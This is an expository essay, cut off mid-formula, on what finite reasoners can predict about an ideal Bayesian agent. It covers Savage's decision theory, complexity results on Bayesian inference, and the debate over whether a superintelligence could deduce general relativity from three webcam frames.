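# Predicting an ideal Bayesian agent: what a finite reasoner can and cannot know

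## The ideal Bayesian agent and three ways of predicting it

An ideal Bayesian agent is an imaginary reasoner with no limit on computation. Its degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, it revises them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and it picks the act with the highest expected utility. Philosophers use it as a standard for rational belief, economists use it as a model of choice, and some AI researchers use it to describe what a very capable machine might approximate. People in all these fields argue from what the agent would believe or do. For example, they might argue that an ideal agent with this evidence would think the hypothesis likely, so we should too.

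Anyone who argues this way is making a prediction as a finite reasoner, meaning a person or machine with limited time, memory and data. Sometimes those limits don't matter, but at other times the prediction amounts to claiming to have done a calculation that nobody could do. Much the same is true of predictions about a superhuman agent, meaning one that outperforms every human in some domain. Such an agent need not be ideal, since a chess program can beat every grandmaster and still lose to a better program.

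### The parts of the agent

The usual description of the agent comes from *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), first published in 1954. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, and exactly one state is true. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act assigns a consequence to each state. In Savage's example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be good or rotten, which gives two states. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and ruins the other five if it is rotten. Using the saucer protects the five eggs but leaves a saucer to wash in either state.

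On top of this the agent has two sets of numbers. Its credences are degrees of belief, expressed as probabilities, and they add up to one over the states. Its utilities measure how good each consequence is. A medical example shows how the two combine. Suppose that 1% of people have a certain disease, that treatment always works but is unpleasant, and that the agent's utilities are these:

| Act | Patient ill | Patient healthy |
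|---|---|---|
| Treat | −1 | −1 |
| Do not treat | −10 | 0 |

The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities in each possible state, weighted by the agent's credence in that state. If p is the agent's credence that the patient is ill, treating has expected utility −1 and not treating has expected utility −10p. So the agent treats whenever p is above 10%. If it knows only the 1% base rate, its credence is 1% and it does not treat.

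Now the patient takes a test. The test comes up positive for 90% of ill people and for 5% of healthy people; these figures are the likelihoods, the probability of the evidence in each state. The credence before the result is the prior, the credence after it is the posterior, and Bayes' rule leads from one to the other:

P(ill | positive) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 15%

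In a group of 10,000 people, 100 are ill and 90 of them test positive, while 495 of the 9,900 healthy people also test positive. Only about 15% of the people who test positive are therefore ill, but the agent still treats them because 15% is above the 10% threshold for treatment.

### What happens when the problem grows

Two states are easy to go through, but Savage points out that a dozen eggs, each of which may be rotten, make 2^12 states, or 4,096. A hundred yes-or-no facts make 2^100 states, roughly 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that checked a billion states a second would need about 40 trillion years to go through them once.

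Nobody would need to go through them all if the facts were unrelated, but they usually are related. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of a patient who takes five tests for one disease. If the tests err independently, ten numbers describe them fully (two for each test). If a false positive on one test makes a false positive on another more likely, the general description takes 62 numbers, and for twenty tests it takes about two million. Ignoring these connections can lead to large errors. With the error rates above, two independent positives would raise the credence from 1% to 77%, but if the second test always repeats the first one's result, the credence should stay at 15% after the second positive.

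### What the idealisation assumes

The ideal Bayesian agent can be uncertain about any matter of fact. In the example, it treats a patient who is probably healthy. This uncertainty distinguishes it from the "economic man" of older theory, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, has complete information about his options and perfect foresight of their consequences.

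The ideal Bayesian agent is logically omniscient, which means that it is certain of every logical truth and of everything that follows from its beliefs. A logical truth holds in every state, so its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all states, which is one. Savage noted in a footnote that his idealised person cannot be uncertain about any mathematical proposition that some procedure could decide. A real person can easily be unsure of the thousandth digit of π, although no observation of the world would help and hard thinking would settle it.

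The agent also needs a complete set of hypotheses. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a possibility that starts at zero stays at zero. If another infection also triggers the test and the agent has no state for it, no run of odd results will lead the agent to suspect it. Savage's remedy is to add states. A cook who does not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet faces four states instead of two. This works, but each such doubt doubles the number of states, and the remedy only helps with doubts that someone has thought of. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains a more drastic remedy, the Solomonoff prior, which covers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight.

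The ideal agent also has complete access to its own evidence, and computation takes it no time or effort. *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* (Thorstad, 2023) quotes the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood's image for this combination, "an angel perched inside the thinker's head". The angel knows every fact about the thinker's mental states and does whatever calculations they call for. A tired doctor may be unsure whether the test strip she looked at an hour ago showed a faint line. The ideal agent always knows what it saw, though it may be unsure what the line means.

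### Why anyone takes this as a standard

The first of the three main arguments is Savage's representation theorem. If a person's preferences among acts satisfy seven postulates, including that they form a consistent ordering, the person chooses as though maximising expected utility for some set of probabilities and utilities.

The Dutch book argument uses bets. Someone with 60% credence in rain and 60% credence in no rain will pay 60 cents for each of two tickets, one worth a dollar if it rains and the other worth a dollar if it does not, and will lose 20 cents either way. The accuracy argument instead measures the squared distance between credences and the truth. Those two credences have an error of 0.52 whether or not it rains, while a pair of 50% credences has an error of 0.50, so the incoherent pair is further from the truth in both cases.

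None of these arguments is beyond dispute. The economist Ken Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, notes that the betting argument assumes a person who will take one side or the other of any bet on offer, and he doubts that any financier has ever felt bound to do so. A more important limit for prediction is that the arguments constrain the form of a person's beliefs but leave the prior open. A second agent that starts from 0.01% instead of 1% would have a credence of about 0.2% after the positive test and send the patient home, without breaking any rule of coherence. Savage accepted this, and wrote that until someone shows otherwise we must expect that reasoning will not bring about complete agreement. Binmore gives the more extreme example of a gambler who feels lucky at roulette. If her bets are consistent, then by the theory's standard her probabilities are as respectable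 as those of someone who uses the known odds.

So "the ideal agent would treat" is a definite claim only once somebody specifies the prior and the utilities. If the untreated disease meant a loss of 5 units instead of 10, for example, the threshold would be 20% and the first agent would not treat either. This is a small problem in medicine, because people have counted the cases and we can look up the base rate. Binmore himself does not object to priors that have a good record in similar problems. The problem grows as the subject becomes less like anything people have counted.

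### Early doubts about finite minds

Savage did not think that people could live by his theory. In principle, his agent makes a single decision, choosing a plan for its whole life that covers every contingency. He linked this to the proverb "Look before you leap". He called the full version "utterly ridiculous" because the task is nothing like anything people can do, and added that we could not even plan a picnic or play chess that way. People can instead cut out a small world, a problem with few enough states and acts that looking before leaping is feasible. He could give no general rule for choosing a small world, and thought the choice was a matter of judgement and experience.

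He also worked out something that can go wrong in the cutting. The states of a small world lump together many states of the full, or grand, world, and the prizes in it are really gambles, whose worth depends on details that the small world omits. Savage's car buyer will get more out of a convertible if his long holiday in a warm place comes off. Suppose that a person's choices in the small world satisfy all the postulates. They then reveal a probability Q for each event B, and Savage's formula for it amounts to this:

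Q(B) = P(B) × (average worth of the prize if B obtains) / (average worth of the prize overall)

Here P is the person's credence in the grand world. Suppose she has a 1% credence that she is ill, and a cash prize would be worth twice as much to her if she were. Her bets will imply a probability of nearly 2%. The bets are sound, but anyone who infers her credence from them will overestimate it by a factor of nearly two. Savage found the condition under which P and Q agree, but it didn't satisfy him because it seemed impossible to check without taking the grand world "much too seriously".

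Binmore complains that later Bayesians dropped the restriction and treat the theory as the rational way to decide everywhere. He compares them to people who go on using flat geometry on a round earth. He argues that in a large world, events will come up whose implications nobody had worked through, and that it would be foolish not to think again then, even if that means departing from Bayes' rule. This seems right about people, but it leaves open what an agent with unlimited computation would do, since such an agent would have worked through every implication beforehand. The argument is still relevant to the predictor, who has to model the agent from inside a small world of his own choosing.

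Logical omniscience drew a separate objection. In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967, reprinted as Hacking 2012), the philosopher Ian Hacking considered a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, she has to compute the digit, even if that costs more than the prize. Hacking proposed requiring her to be certain only of statements she knows to be logical truths. Savage had doubted that a formal theory could accommodate uncertainty about mathematics at all, though he mentioned Hacking's contrary view in the second edition of his book. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein still listed reasoning under logical uncertainty as a research topic.

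Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* gives a version of a principle named after the statistician I. J. Good, which says that a rational decision maker never turns down free information, because at worst it leaves her where she was. In the disease test example, treating only the patients who test positive has an expected utility of about −0.07, against −0.10 for treating nobody, so the test is worth about 0.03 units before the agent sees the result. She should take the test if it is free and decline it if taking it would lose her more than 0.03 units. Thinking takes effort, so a finite reasoner faces the same trade-off when deciding whether to do a calculation, but working out what the calculation would be worth is itself a calculation. Whether she should try to imitate the ideal agent at all is a separate question from whether she can predict it.

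### Exact simulation, approximate simulation and characterisation

A predictor can know an ideal agent's belief or action in more than one way, and the disease example can illustrate all of them.

Exact simulation means computing the agent's actual belief or act. With two states, this can be done by hand, and the result is a credence of 2/13, so the agent treats. The predictor needs the prior, the likelihoods, the utilities and the agent's evidence. Predicting the act often takes less information than predicting the belief. Any base rate above about 0.6% puts the posterior over the 10% threshold, so a predictor who knows the base rate only to be between 0.7% and 2% can be sure that the agent treats without knowing its exact credence.

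Approximate simulation means running a procedure that takes less computation than the agent's and whose output is provably or measurably close to the agent's. For example, a computer could invent 10,000 patients at random, with the right rates of illness and error, and count how many of those who test positive are ill. The answer would typically be within a point or two of 15%, close enough to settle the treatment. With 200 invented patients there would be about a dozen positives and a typical error of around ten points, which would make the procedure useless here. The accuracy a predictor needs therefore depends on how near the agent is to changing its decision. In large problems exact inference is intractable, as Neyman notes, because it requires a sum or integral over too many dimensions, so statisticians use methods such as Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves among the states and visits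 each roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. The reliability of these methods varies from problem to problem. Treating two copies of one test as independent also takes very little computation, but it doesn't qualify as approximate simulation because it gives 77% where the answer is 15%.

Characterisation means knowing some property of the agent's behaviour without knowing the behaviour itself. A predictor who knows nothing about the agent's prior except that it is neither zero nor one still knows that a positive result will raise the agent's credence, that a negative one will lower it, and that the agent will not refuse the test if it is free. Soares and Fallenstein's example is chess. Nobody can build the full tree of possible games, but a description of the tree is enough to define ideal play. From that description we can prove that a player who searched the whole tree would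 never throw away a won position, although the proof does not identify any of the player's moves.

Characterising the ideal agent takes little work, but it is easy to infer too much from the result. The agent does at least as well as any rival policy when judged by its own prior, which does not guarantee that it will do well in the world. The agent that started with a one in 10,000 probability of illness expects to do best by treating nobody. In a population where 1% are ill, it will do worse than a clerk who treats everyone with a positive test. Anyone who predicts that the agent will succeed is therefore relying on something about its prior or on a record of its past successes.

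What to ask of each case below is which of the three the predictor needs, and whether a finite reasoner could have it.

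## Working out the ideal choice from one hard-to-read signal

In the disease example, the test's error rates were given, so Bayes' rule yielded the posterior in one line. People often lack such rates but do know how the evidence came about. A drug regulator may understand how a drug's safety, the design of the trial and the laboratory's procedures combine to produce a test result. In principle, this knowledge determines how likely the result is if the drug is safe and if it is unsafe. In *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, a preprint from August 2026, Liu asks how long it takes to work out the ideal agent's choice from such knowledge.

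This is a favourable case for a predictor, who lacks only computing time. He has the agent's prior, its utilities, its evidence and a complete account of where the evidence came from. The prior is just a few numbers, so he avoids the problem of uncomputable priors that arises in the next case.

### The regulator's problem

Liu starts from a fixed decision problem with short lists of states and acts, a prior and a table of utilities. Suppose the regulator's credence that the drug is safe is 50%, and she can approve it or reject it. The right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one 0.5, whichever way she errs. The ideal agent would approve the drug if its credence in safety were above 50% and reject it if below.

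The evidence comes from a sampler circuit. A circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns one string of zeros and ones into another, and this one turns the true state and a series of coin flips into a signal. The regulator has the whole wiring diagram and sees one signal, but not the state or the coin flips. She can quickly run the circuit with her own flips, as often as she likes. But she needs the likelihood of the signal in each state, which is the share of all possible sequences of flips that produce it in that state. With 60 flips there are 2^60 sequences, or about 10^18. A computer that checked a billion of them a second would need 37 years, and each extra flip doubles the time.

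The theorems are about whether a shortcut exists. A method for choosing takes the wiring diagram and the signal and returns an act. Liu calls it tractable if its running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. The method also has to work for every circuit the regulator might be given.

### P, NP and PP

The answer depends on conjectures about three classes of yes-or-no questions. A circuit with 60 inputs and one output can illustrate all three. The circuit accepts a setting of its inputs if its output is 1.

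P is the class of questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. Whether the circuit accepts a particular input is a question in P, because we can answer it by evaluating each gate in turn.

NP is the class of questions where a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The question "Does the circuit accept any input at all?" is in NP because an accepted input serves as the proof, although finding one may take a very long search. Every question in NP can be quickly translated into this one, so a fast method for answering it would give a fast method for everything in NP.

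PP includes the question "Does the circuit accept more than half of its inputs?" Finding one accepted input, or even a million, doesn't settle the question. The obvious method is to count the accepted inputs.

Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PP. Computer scientists widely believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they differ, P and PP differ too, so assuming that P differs from PP is safer than assuming that P differs from NP.

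### Choosing exactly as the ideal agent would

Assuming that P differs from PP, Liu proves that a tractable method can always pick the ideal agent's act only if one act is best in every state. If approval were better whether or not the drug was safe, for example, the regulator could approve it without looking at the signal. In every other decision problem, even one with two states and two acts, any tractable method will get some circuits wrong, even among circuits with only two possible signals.

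The proof hides a PP question inside the sampler circuit. In the regulator's version, the sampler contains an inner circuit with 60 inputs, which receives 60 coin flips. Let z be the share of its 2^60 inputs that the inner circuit accepts. The sampler's output is either "pass" or "fail". When the inner circuit accepts its coin flips, "pass" comes up with probability 3/4 if the drug is safe and 1/2 if it is unsafe. When the inner circuit rejects them, these two probabilities change places. Therefore:

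P(pass | safe) = (3/4)z + (1/2)(1 − z) = 1/2 + z/4

P(pass | unsafe) = (1/2)z + (3/4)(1 − z) = 3/4 − z/4

The two states are equally likely beforehand, so Bayes' rule gives

P(safe | pass) = (1/2 + z/4) / (5/4) = 0.4 + 0.2z.

The posterior runs from 40%, if the inner circuit accepts nothing, to 60%, if it accepts everything. It crosses the 50% boundary when z is one half. So after a pass, the ideal agent approves the drug if the inner circuit accepts more than half of its inputs, and anyone who could always name the agent's act could answer the PP question. (A small addition to the circuit rules out exact ties.)

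The regulator could estimate z by feeding 10,000 random inputs to the inner circuit and measuring the share it accepts. The standard error would be about 0.005. The posterior moves only a fifth as much as z does, so its standard error would be about 0.001. If z is really 0.6, the posterior is 52%, which is 20 standard errors above the boundary, so she can safely conclude that it exceeds 50%. But if the inner circuit accepts just one input more than half, the posterior exceeds 50% by only about 2 parts in 10^19. To detect this by sampling, she would need more than 10^35 runs, which is far more work than trying every input once.

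In this near-tie, the regulator can simulate the agent's credence to within about a tenth of a percentage point and still cannot tell what the agent would do. This is a failure if she wants to predict the agent's act, but it hardly matters if she only wants to decide well. In this problem, the expected utility of approving exceeds that of rejecting by exactly the posterior minus 0.5, so choosing the wrong act in a near-tie loses her almost no expected utility.

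### Choosing nearly as well

The problem remains hard even if we only ask the regulator to choose nearly as well as the ideal agent. Liu's theorem on approximation concerns methods that guarantee, after every possible signal, at least some fraction of the best act's expected utility. The regulator can guarantee 50% without looking at any evidence by approving every drug, since she then gets at least 0.5 where the best act would have given 1. Assuming that P differs from NP, no tractable method can guarantee more than 50%.

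The percentages mean little because they depend on where the utility scale starts. If we add 100 to every utility, no choice changes, but approving every drug now guarantees 99.5% of the best possible result, and the regulator cannot guarantee 99.6%. On either scale, the regulator cannot use the signal to get a better guarantee.

In the hard cases in this proof, one choice is much better than the other. Suppose the sampler contains two inner circuits, A and B, each with 60 input bits. If the drug is safe, "pass" appears exactly when A accepts the coin flips, and if it is unsafe, "pass" appears exactly when B accepts them. Suppose also that A accepts only one of the 2^60 possible inputs and B accepts none. A pass then proves that the drug is safe, so the ideal agent is certain of it, and rejecting the drug would lose half of the utility. But if the regulator tries 10,000 random inputs on each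 circuit, she will almost certainly see no acceptances from either, and she will have no reason to think the drug is safe rather than unsafe.

The proof shows that a method guaranteeing 51% of the best result would give a fast answer to the NP question. Suppose the method returns "approve" after a pass. Then the pass cannot be proof that the drug is unsafe, since approving would then give only 50% of the best result. This rules out the case where only B accepts something. So if either circuit accepts something, A does, and we can discard B. If the method returns "reject", we can discard A by the same reasoning.

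We could use the method to find out whether a given circuit with 60 inputs ever accepts. Setting the first input to 0 gives one smaller circuit, and setting it to 1 gives another. We use the method to discard one of them, split the other on the second input, and continue. After 60 rounds every input has a value, and we run the original circuit on those values. The answer is yes if it accepts and no otherwise. This would replace a search through 2^60 combinations with 60 quick steps, which people who believe that P differs from NP think is impossible.

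One objection is that the troublesome pass would come up only about once in 2 × 10^18 uses of the circuits above, so a regulator could reasonably accept a bad decision after it. Liu addresses this by also judging methods on their average result over all signals. Sampling then works well if there are few possible signals. The regulator runs the sampler many times for each state, counts how often each signal appears, and uses the counts in place of the likelihoods. For her problem, which has two possible signals, the paper's bound is about 4,750 runs per state. That is enough to get at least 95% of the ideal agent's average utility, with 99% confidence, however complicated the circuit is.

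The number of runs grows with the number of possible signals. A thousand signals require about 500,000 runs per state, and 60-bit signals require around 6 × 10^20. A lab report or a photograph is much longer than 60 bits, so any particular one can be as rare as the troublesome pass. For circuits with no limit on the number of signals, Liu proves that no tractable method can guarantee even a good average. In the regulator's problem, no such method can guarantee more than 75% of the ideal agent's average, which the regulator can guarantee by ignoring the evidence. This result needs a stronger assumption, roughly that no fast method can always tell whether two random processes have almost the same outputs or almost entirely different ones. Several encryption systems rely on problems of this kind being hard.

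Public-key encryption is another example. Anybody can encrypt a message with a public key, so an eavesdropper may know exactly how the sender turned a message into the ciphertext in front of him. The ideal agent would read it immediately. The eavesdropper can characterise the agent's knowledge, since he can be confident that it would know the message, without having any idea what the message says.

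### The older results on Bayesian networks

Computer scientists had reached similar conclusions about Bayesian networks, which compactly represent many connected probabilities. A network has a node for each variable and arrows from each variable to those it directly influences. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every setting of the nodes that point to it. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating probabilities exactly in such networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

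A construction in Kwisthout's *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* shows why computing a probability in such a network can be hard. In the formula "neither x nor y, and not z", each letter stands for a statement that may be true or false. Each letter gets a node that is true with probability one half, and each "and", "or" and "not" gets a node whose table copies the rule for that word. One of the eight combinations of true and false makes the formula true, so the final node is true with probability 1/8. For a formula with many letters, deciding whether this probability is above zero answers an NP question, and finding its exact value means counting the combinations that make the formula true. In 1996 Dan Roth connected a broad class of probabilistic and logical reasoning to the same counting problem.

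In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method for approximating probabilities given some evidence can guarantee an error smaller than 50 percentage points. Always answering "50%" already gives that guarantee. The result holds even if the evidence is a single variable and no node has more than three arrows pointing to it. Likewise, no such method for the regulator's problem has a better guarantee than ignoring the evidence. Liu adds that the difficulty remains even when the states and acts are few and fixed and we ask only for an act, not a probability.

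*Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011) argues that approximation does not solve the problem. It was a reply to cognitive scientists who model the mind as Bayesian and who, despite these theorems, often said that the brain approximates calculations too hard for it to do exactly. The paper discusses finding the most probable explanation, which is the most probable way of marking every hypothesis in a set true or false, given some observations. This is NP-hard, and so is finding an explanation that is almost as probable as the best one, or one whose probability is above some fixed level, however low.

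They accept that sampling programs often run fast and give good answers, but say that the programs do so only on a restricted range of inputs, and that this restriction makes the task feasible. So a modeller who says that the mind approximates Bayesian reasoning also has to say on which inputs it does so. This seems right, and it applies equally to someone who admits that he can't compute what the ideal agent would believe but expects to get close.

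### Why many real cases are easier

All of these are worst-case results. They rule out a single fast method that works for every circuit or network, but Liu is explicit that they don't make every signal hard to interpret. They also describe how the work grows with the size of the problem, so they reveal little about small problems. A computer that tries a billion inputs a second could check a 20-input circuit in a thousandth of a second, and a thousand such computers could check the 60-input circuit in about two weeks. The circuits in the proofs are also built to hide a hard question, and laboratories don't design tests that way. Nobody has established how often hard cases come up in practice. They might be more common where the sender of a signal gains from confusing the receiver, a possibility Liu leaves for later work.

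Several known conditions make the calculation feasible. The best understood is low treewidth, where treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (Richardson, Halpern and De Sa, 2023) gives the definition. We group the variables into overlapping clusters and arrange the clusters in a tree, so that directly connected variables share a cluster and any variable found in two clusters is also in every cluster between them. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest cluster in the arrangement that keeps that cluster as small as possible. An exact method then goes through the combinations inside each cluster and passes the results along the tree. With 1,000 yes-or-no variables and a treewidth of 5, this takes at most about 64,000 combinations instead of 2^1000.

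A network of one disease and five independent tests has a treewidth of 1, and adding more independent tests doesn't change that. If every test's errors depend on every other test's, all the variables end up in one cluster, and the tree saves no work. Richardson and colleagues note that, under widely believed assumptions, every class of networks that allows fast exact calculation has bounded treewidth.

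Approximation is also easy in some cases, which depend more on the probabilities than on the shape of the network. Without evidence, we can simply run the model forward many times and count the results. Evidence makes this harder because we have to discard every run that doesn't match what we observed. Enough runs remain if the observation is fairly common. In the disease example, about 585 of 10,000 simulated patients test positive. But if the observation has a probability of one in 10^18, 10,000 runs will almost certainly leave none to count.

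Inference is also easier when no probabilities are extreme. *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) proves hardness for networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. The measure of extremeness is the highest probability that a variable's value can have, depending on the variables that influence it, divided by the lowest. If a test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones, the ratio is 18. Kwisthout reports that sampling takes only polynomial time if these ratios have a fixed limit, few variables are observed, and the tolerated error is fixed. There is no finite ratio for a test that never gives a false positive, or for a logic gate, whose table contains only zeros and ones. The circuits in the hardness proofs are therefore outside this easy class.

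A guarantee of polynomial time can still be useless in practice. *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* (Dagum and Horvitz, 2013; originally a 1992 conference paper) gives a limit on the running time of an earlier family of sampling methods, in which each variable's ratio is raised to the eighth power. For the disease and its one test, this is a factor of 18^8, or about 11 billion, although the exact answer takes one line of arithmetic. These guarantees show which problems stay manageable as they grow, but they may greatly overestimate the running time for a particular problem.

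### How to tell whether a case is easy

A finite reasoner should have some reason to think a case is easy before predicting what the ideal agent would do in it. Some such reasons are easy to find. The table of utilities shows whether one act is best in every state. Trial runs of the model show how often the observed signal appears. If it appears often, the runs that produced it also show roughly where the posterior lies and how far it is from the decision boundary. A reasoner who has arranged the variables into a tree of small clusters can check the arrangement and then calculate the answer exactly.

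In other cases, it is hard to find out whether a problem is easy. Richardson and colleagues note that determining a network's treewidth is NP-hard, although a tree of clusters takes little time to build once we know that the treewidth is small. Dagum and Chavez's *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* (1993) describes a similar problem with sampling. The number of samples needed for a given relative accuracy is finite only if the probability being estimated is above zero, and it is NP-hard to find out whether it is above zero.

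The ratios for all the variables combine into a single "dependence value". Dagum and Horvitz describe it as easy to compute, but Kwisthout writes that it normally can't be computed before the approximation. They seem to disagree because they define it differently. Dagum and Horvitz take the highest and lowest probabilities from the network's tables, which anyone can read. Kwisthout uses probabilities that already take all the evidence into account, which are what the reasoner is trying to find.

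Another approach is to look for provable limits on the probability instead of its exact value. Ge, Juba and Nilsson (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes*, describe a restricted logical language in which a computer can find, in polynomial time, the tightest limits that proofs of a given size and complexity can establish. If a method like this showed that the posterior was between 55% and 80%, the regulator would know what the ideal agent would do, and know that she knew it, without knowing the agent's credence. If the limits were 10% and 90%, she would learn that this method doesn't settle her case.

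A failed search for an easy route is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Suppose the regulator has a real pass and 10,000 trial runs haven't produced another. She can conclude that a pass is rare, with a probability most likely below 3 in 10,000, but not that the pass is uninformative. Her own credence that the drug is safe may reasonably stay at 50%, but she has no grounds for thinking that the ideal agent's is also 50%. It could be close to 0% or 100%.

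## What a superintelligence could infer from three frames of a falling apple

The drug regulator in the last case lacked only computing time. People also make predictions about ideal agents whose priors they don't know.

In the moral of his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that a Bayesian superintelligence looking through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. In a 2023 reply, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal argued that the claim is wrong or at least misleading, though nobody could run such an agent to check.

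### The story and its moral

The story takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, in a pattern timed to line up only as seen from Earth. People read each change as a bit. Within hours they notice that the sequence nearly repeats every 32 bits and again after 16,384, which suggests a grid with 512 cells per row. The stars stop after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits.

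Physicists then have ten years to study the grid. Two models survive, one treating the grid as a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space and the other as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that update by a fixed rule. To guard against models that merely fit known data, people show bright students only the first 32 rows and test the students' models on the other 224. When a second grid arrives, its first 128 bits fit small motions of the five-dimensional objects and rule out the leading automata. The third grid shows accelerations and forces a major revision of the physics. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as expected.

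Each grid is a frame of video from a slower and less intelligent species. The humans play the part of the superintelligence and eventually outwit that species.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He says one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. (If an agent has credence p that the next bit will be 1, the expected share it eliminates is 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half.) Three small webcam frames of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits of colour per pixel, hold 22 million bits. If all of them were relevant, they would be more than enough to identify the laws of physics, which Yudkowsky puts at only about 500 bits, according to a commenter under titotal's post. But Yudkowsky also says that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with, so the inference depends on how many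 of the 22 million bits are related to gravity.

The story's claims are weaker than its moral. Its physicists work out the motions they can see, but find that their equations are too few to describe a whole universe, and millennia later they still don't know all the physics.

### Two readings of the claim

Yudkowsky says that general relativity would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", but still "under direct consideration". This could mean only that general relativity is one of the agent's many hypotheses, or, more strongly, that the agent thinks it is reasonably likely.

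titotal's post argues against something close to the strong reading. He takes Yudkowsky to mean that Newtonian gravity would be near the top of the agent's list of hypotheses after three frames, and that general relativity would be decently likely after one frame of an apple and one of a blade of grass. He grants that the agent might invent the equations while playing with mathematics, but says that a monkey at a typewriter could also write them down without deducing anything.

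These readings are far apart. A theory with one chance in a thousand may be well worth testing, although nobody should bet on it at even odds. "Under direct consideration" seems to mean something like this, and this intermediate reading is much harder to assess than either extreme.

### What three frames contain

A superintelligence could learn a good deal from the frames, as titotal accepts. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near its centre move further across the picture than points near its edge, which suggests a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame shows that speeds can change. He argues that after this each new frame soon adds much less, and that frame 21 adds little to the first 20.

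Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames a second and each pixel covers a millimetre of the scene. An apple released at the first frame has fallen about 5 mm by the second and 22 mm by the third. From these positions the agent can calculate one acceleration, about 11 pixels per frame per frame. It would need a fourth frame to check that the acceleration is constant. It also doesn't know how long a frame lasts or how much of the scene a pixel covers.

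According to Newton, every mass attracts every other, so titotal asks whether the webcam could pick up the attraction between two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart. The force is

F = Gm²/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1²) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons,

which is close to his figure of 2 × 10⁻¹². But he gives the same number for the acceleration, and dividing the force by 0.1 kg gives 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s², more than ten times as much. In empty space the apples would meet after about 30 hours, where he has five days.

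His argument still holds after the correction. Between the first frame and the third, each apple would move about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ metres towards the other, and a pixel is 17 billion times wider than that. He estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, about seven billion times the gravitational attraction between the apples. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls, but he needed a 160 kg ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind.

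titotal thinks that two apples falling side by side are evidence against Newtonian gravity for an agent that knows nothing of the Earth. This is partly right. Newton's theory with the true value of G predicts exactly what the frames show. But the agent doesn't know G, so it has to spread its credence over many values, and the frames rule out those that would have pulled the apples visibly together. Newtonian gravity therefore loses credence relative to a theory on which apples don't attract each other.

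Newton's theory also needs a body outside the picture that is some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. Several other explanations do without one. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might exert a constant force on everything, or objects might simply accelerate unless something stops them. (The spaceship is an awkward example for titotal, because Einstein started from the idea that a person inside such a ship could not tell it from a room on a planet.)

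Even if the agent guesses that masses attract, it has no evidence about how the force changes with distance. The Earth's pull differs by about three parts in ten million between the top and bottom of a picture one metre high, so an inverse-cube law would fit the frames as well as an inverse-square law. One commenter replied that an inverse-square law is the natural guess in three dimensions, and titotal agreed that it would be worth considering but said that nothing in three frames shows the force varying at all.

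General relativity is even harder to detect. According to titotal, astronomers had two main pieces of evidence for it: the bending of starlight near the Sun, by 1.75 arcseconds, and a slow turning of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain. He puts the unexplained part at 38 arcseconds per century. General relativity gives 43, but the error doesn't affect his argument. At the Earth's surface, relativistic corrections are about one part in a billion, so over a fall of 22 mm they would change the apple's position by less than the width of an atom.

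At the end of the post, titotal reveals that his pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made by code that contained no theory of gravity. An agent that became confident of general relativity by looking at them would have been wrong about how they arose. So nobody can validly deduce general relativity from such pictures, but the agent might still give it some probability. Commenters suggested that a real photograph would contain more information, such as traces of the spectrum of sunlight. titotal answered that a webcam doesn't record a spectrum, only three totals for each pixel, through red, green and blue filters.

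### The Solomonoff prior

The frames can't settle how probable general relativity is, so the answer depends on the prior. Yudkowsky appeals to Solomonoff induction, named after Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it in 1964. As Neth explains in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), we first choose a universal machine U, which can run any program and is in effect a programming language. The Solomonoff prior of a string of bits x is then

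M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

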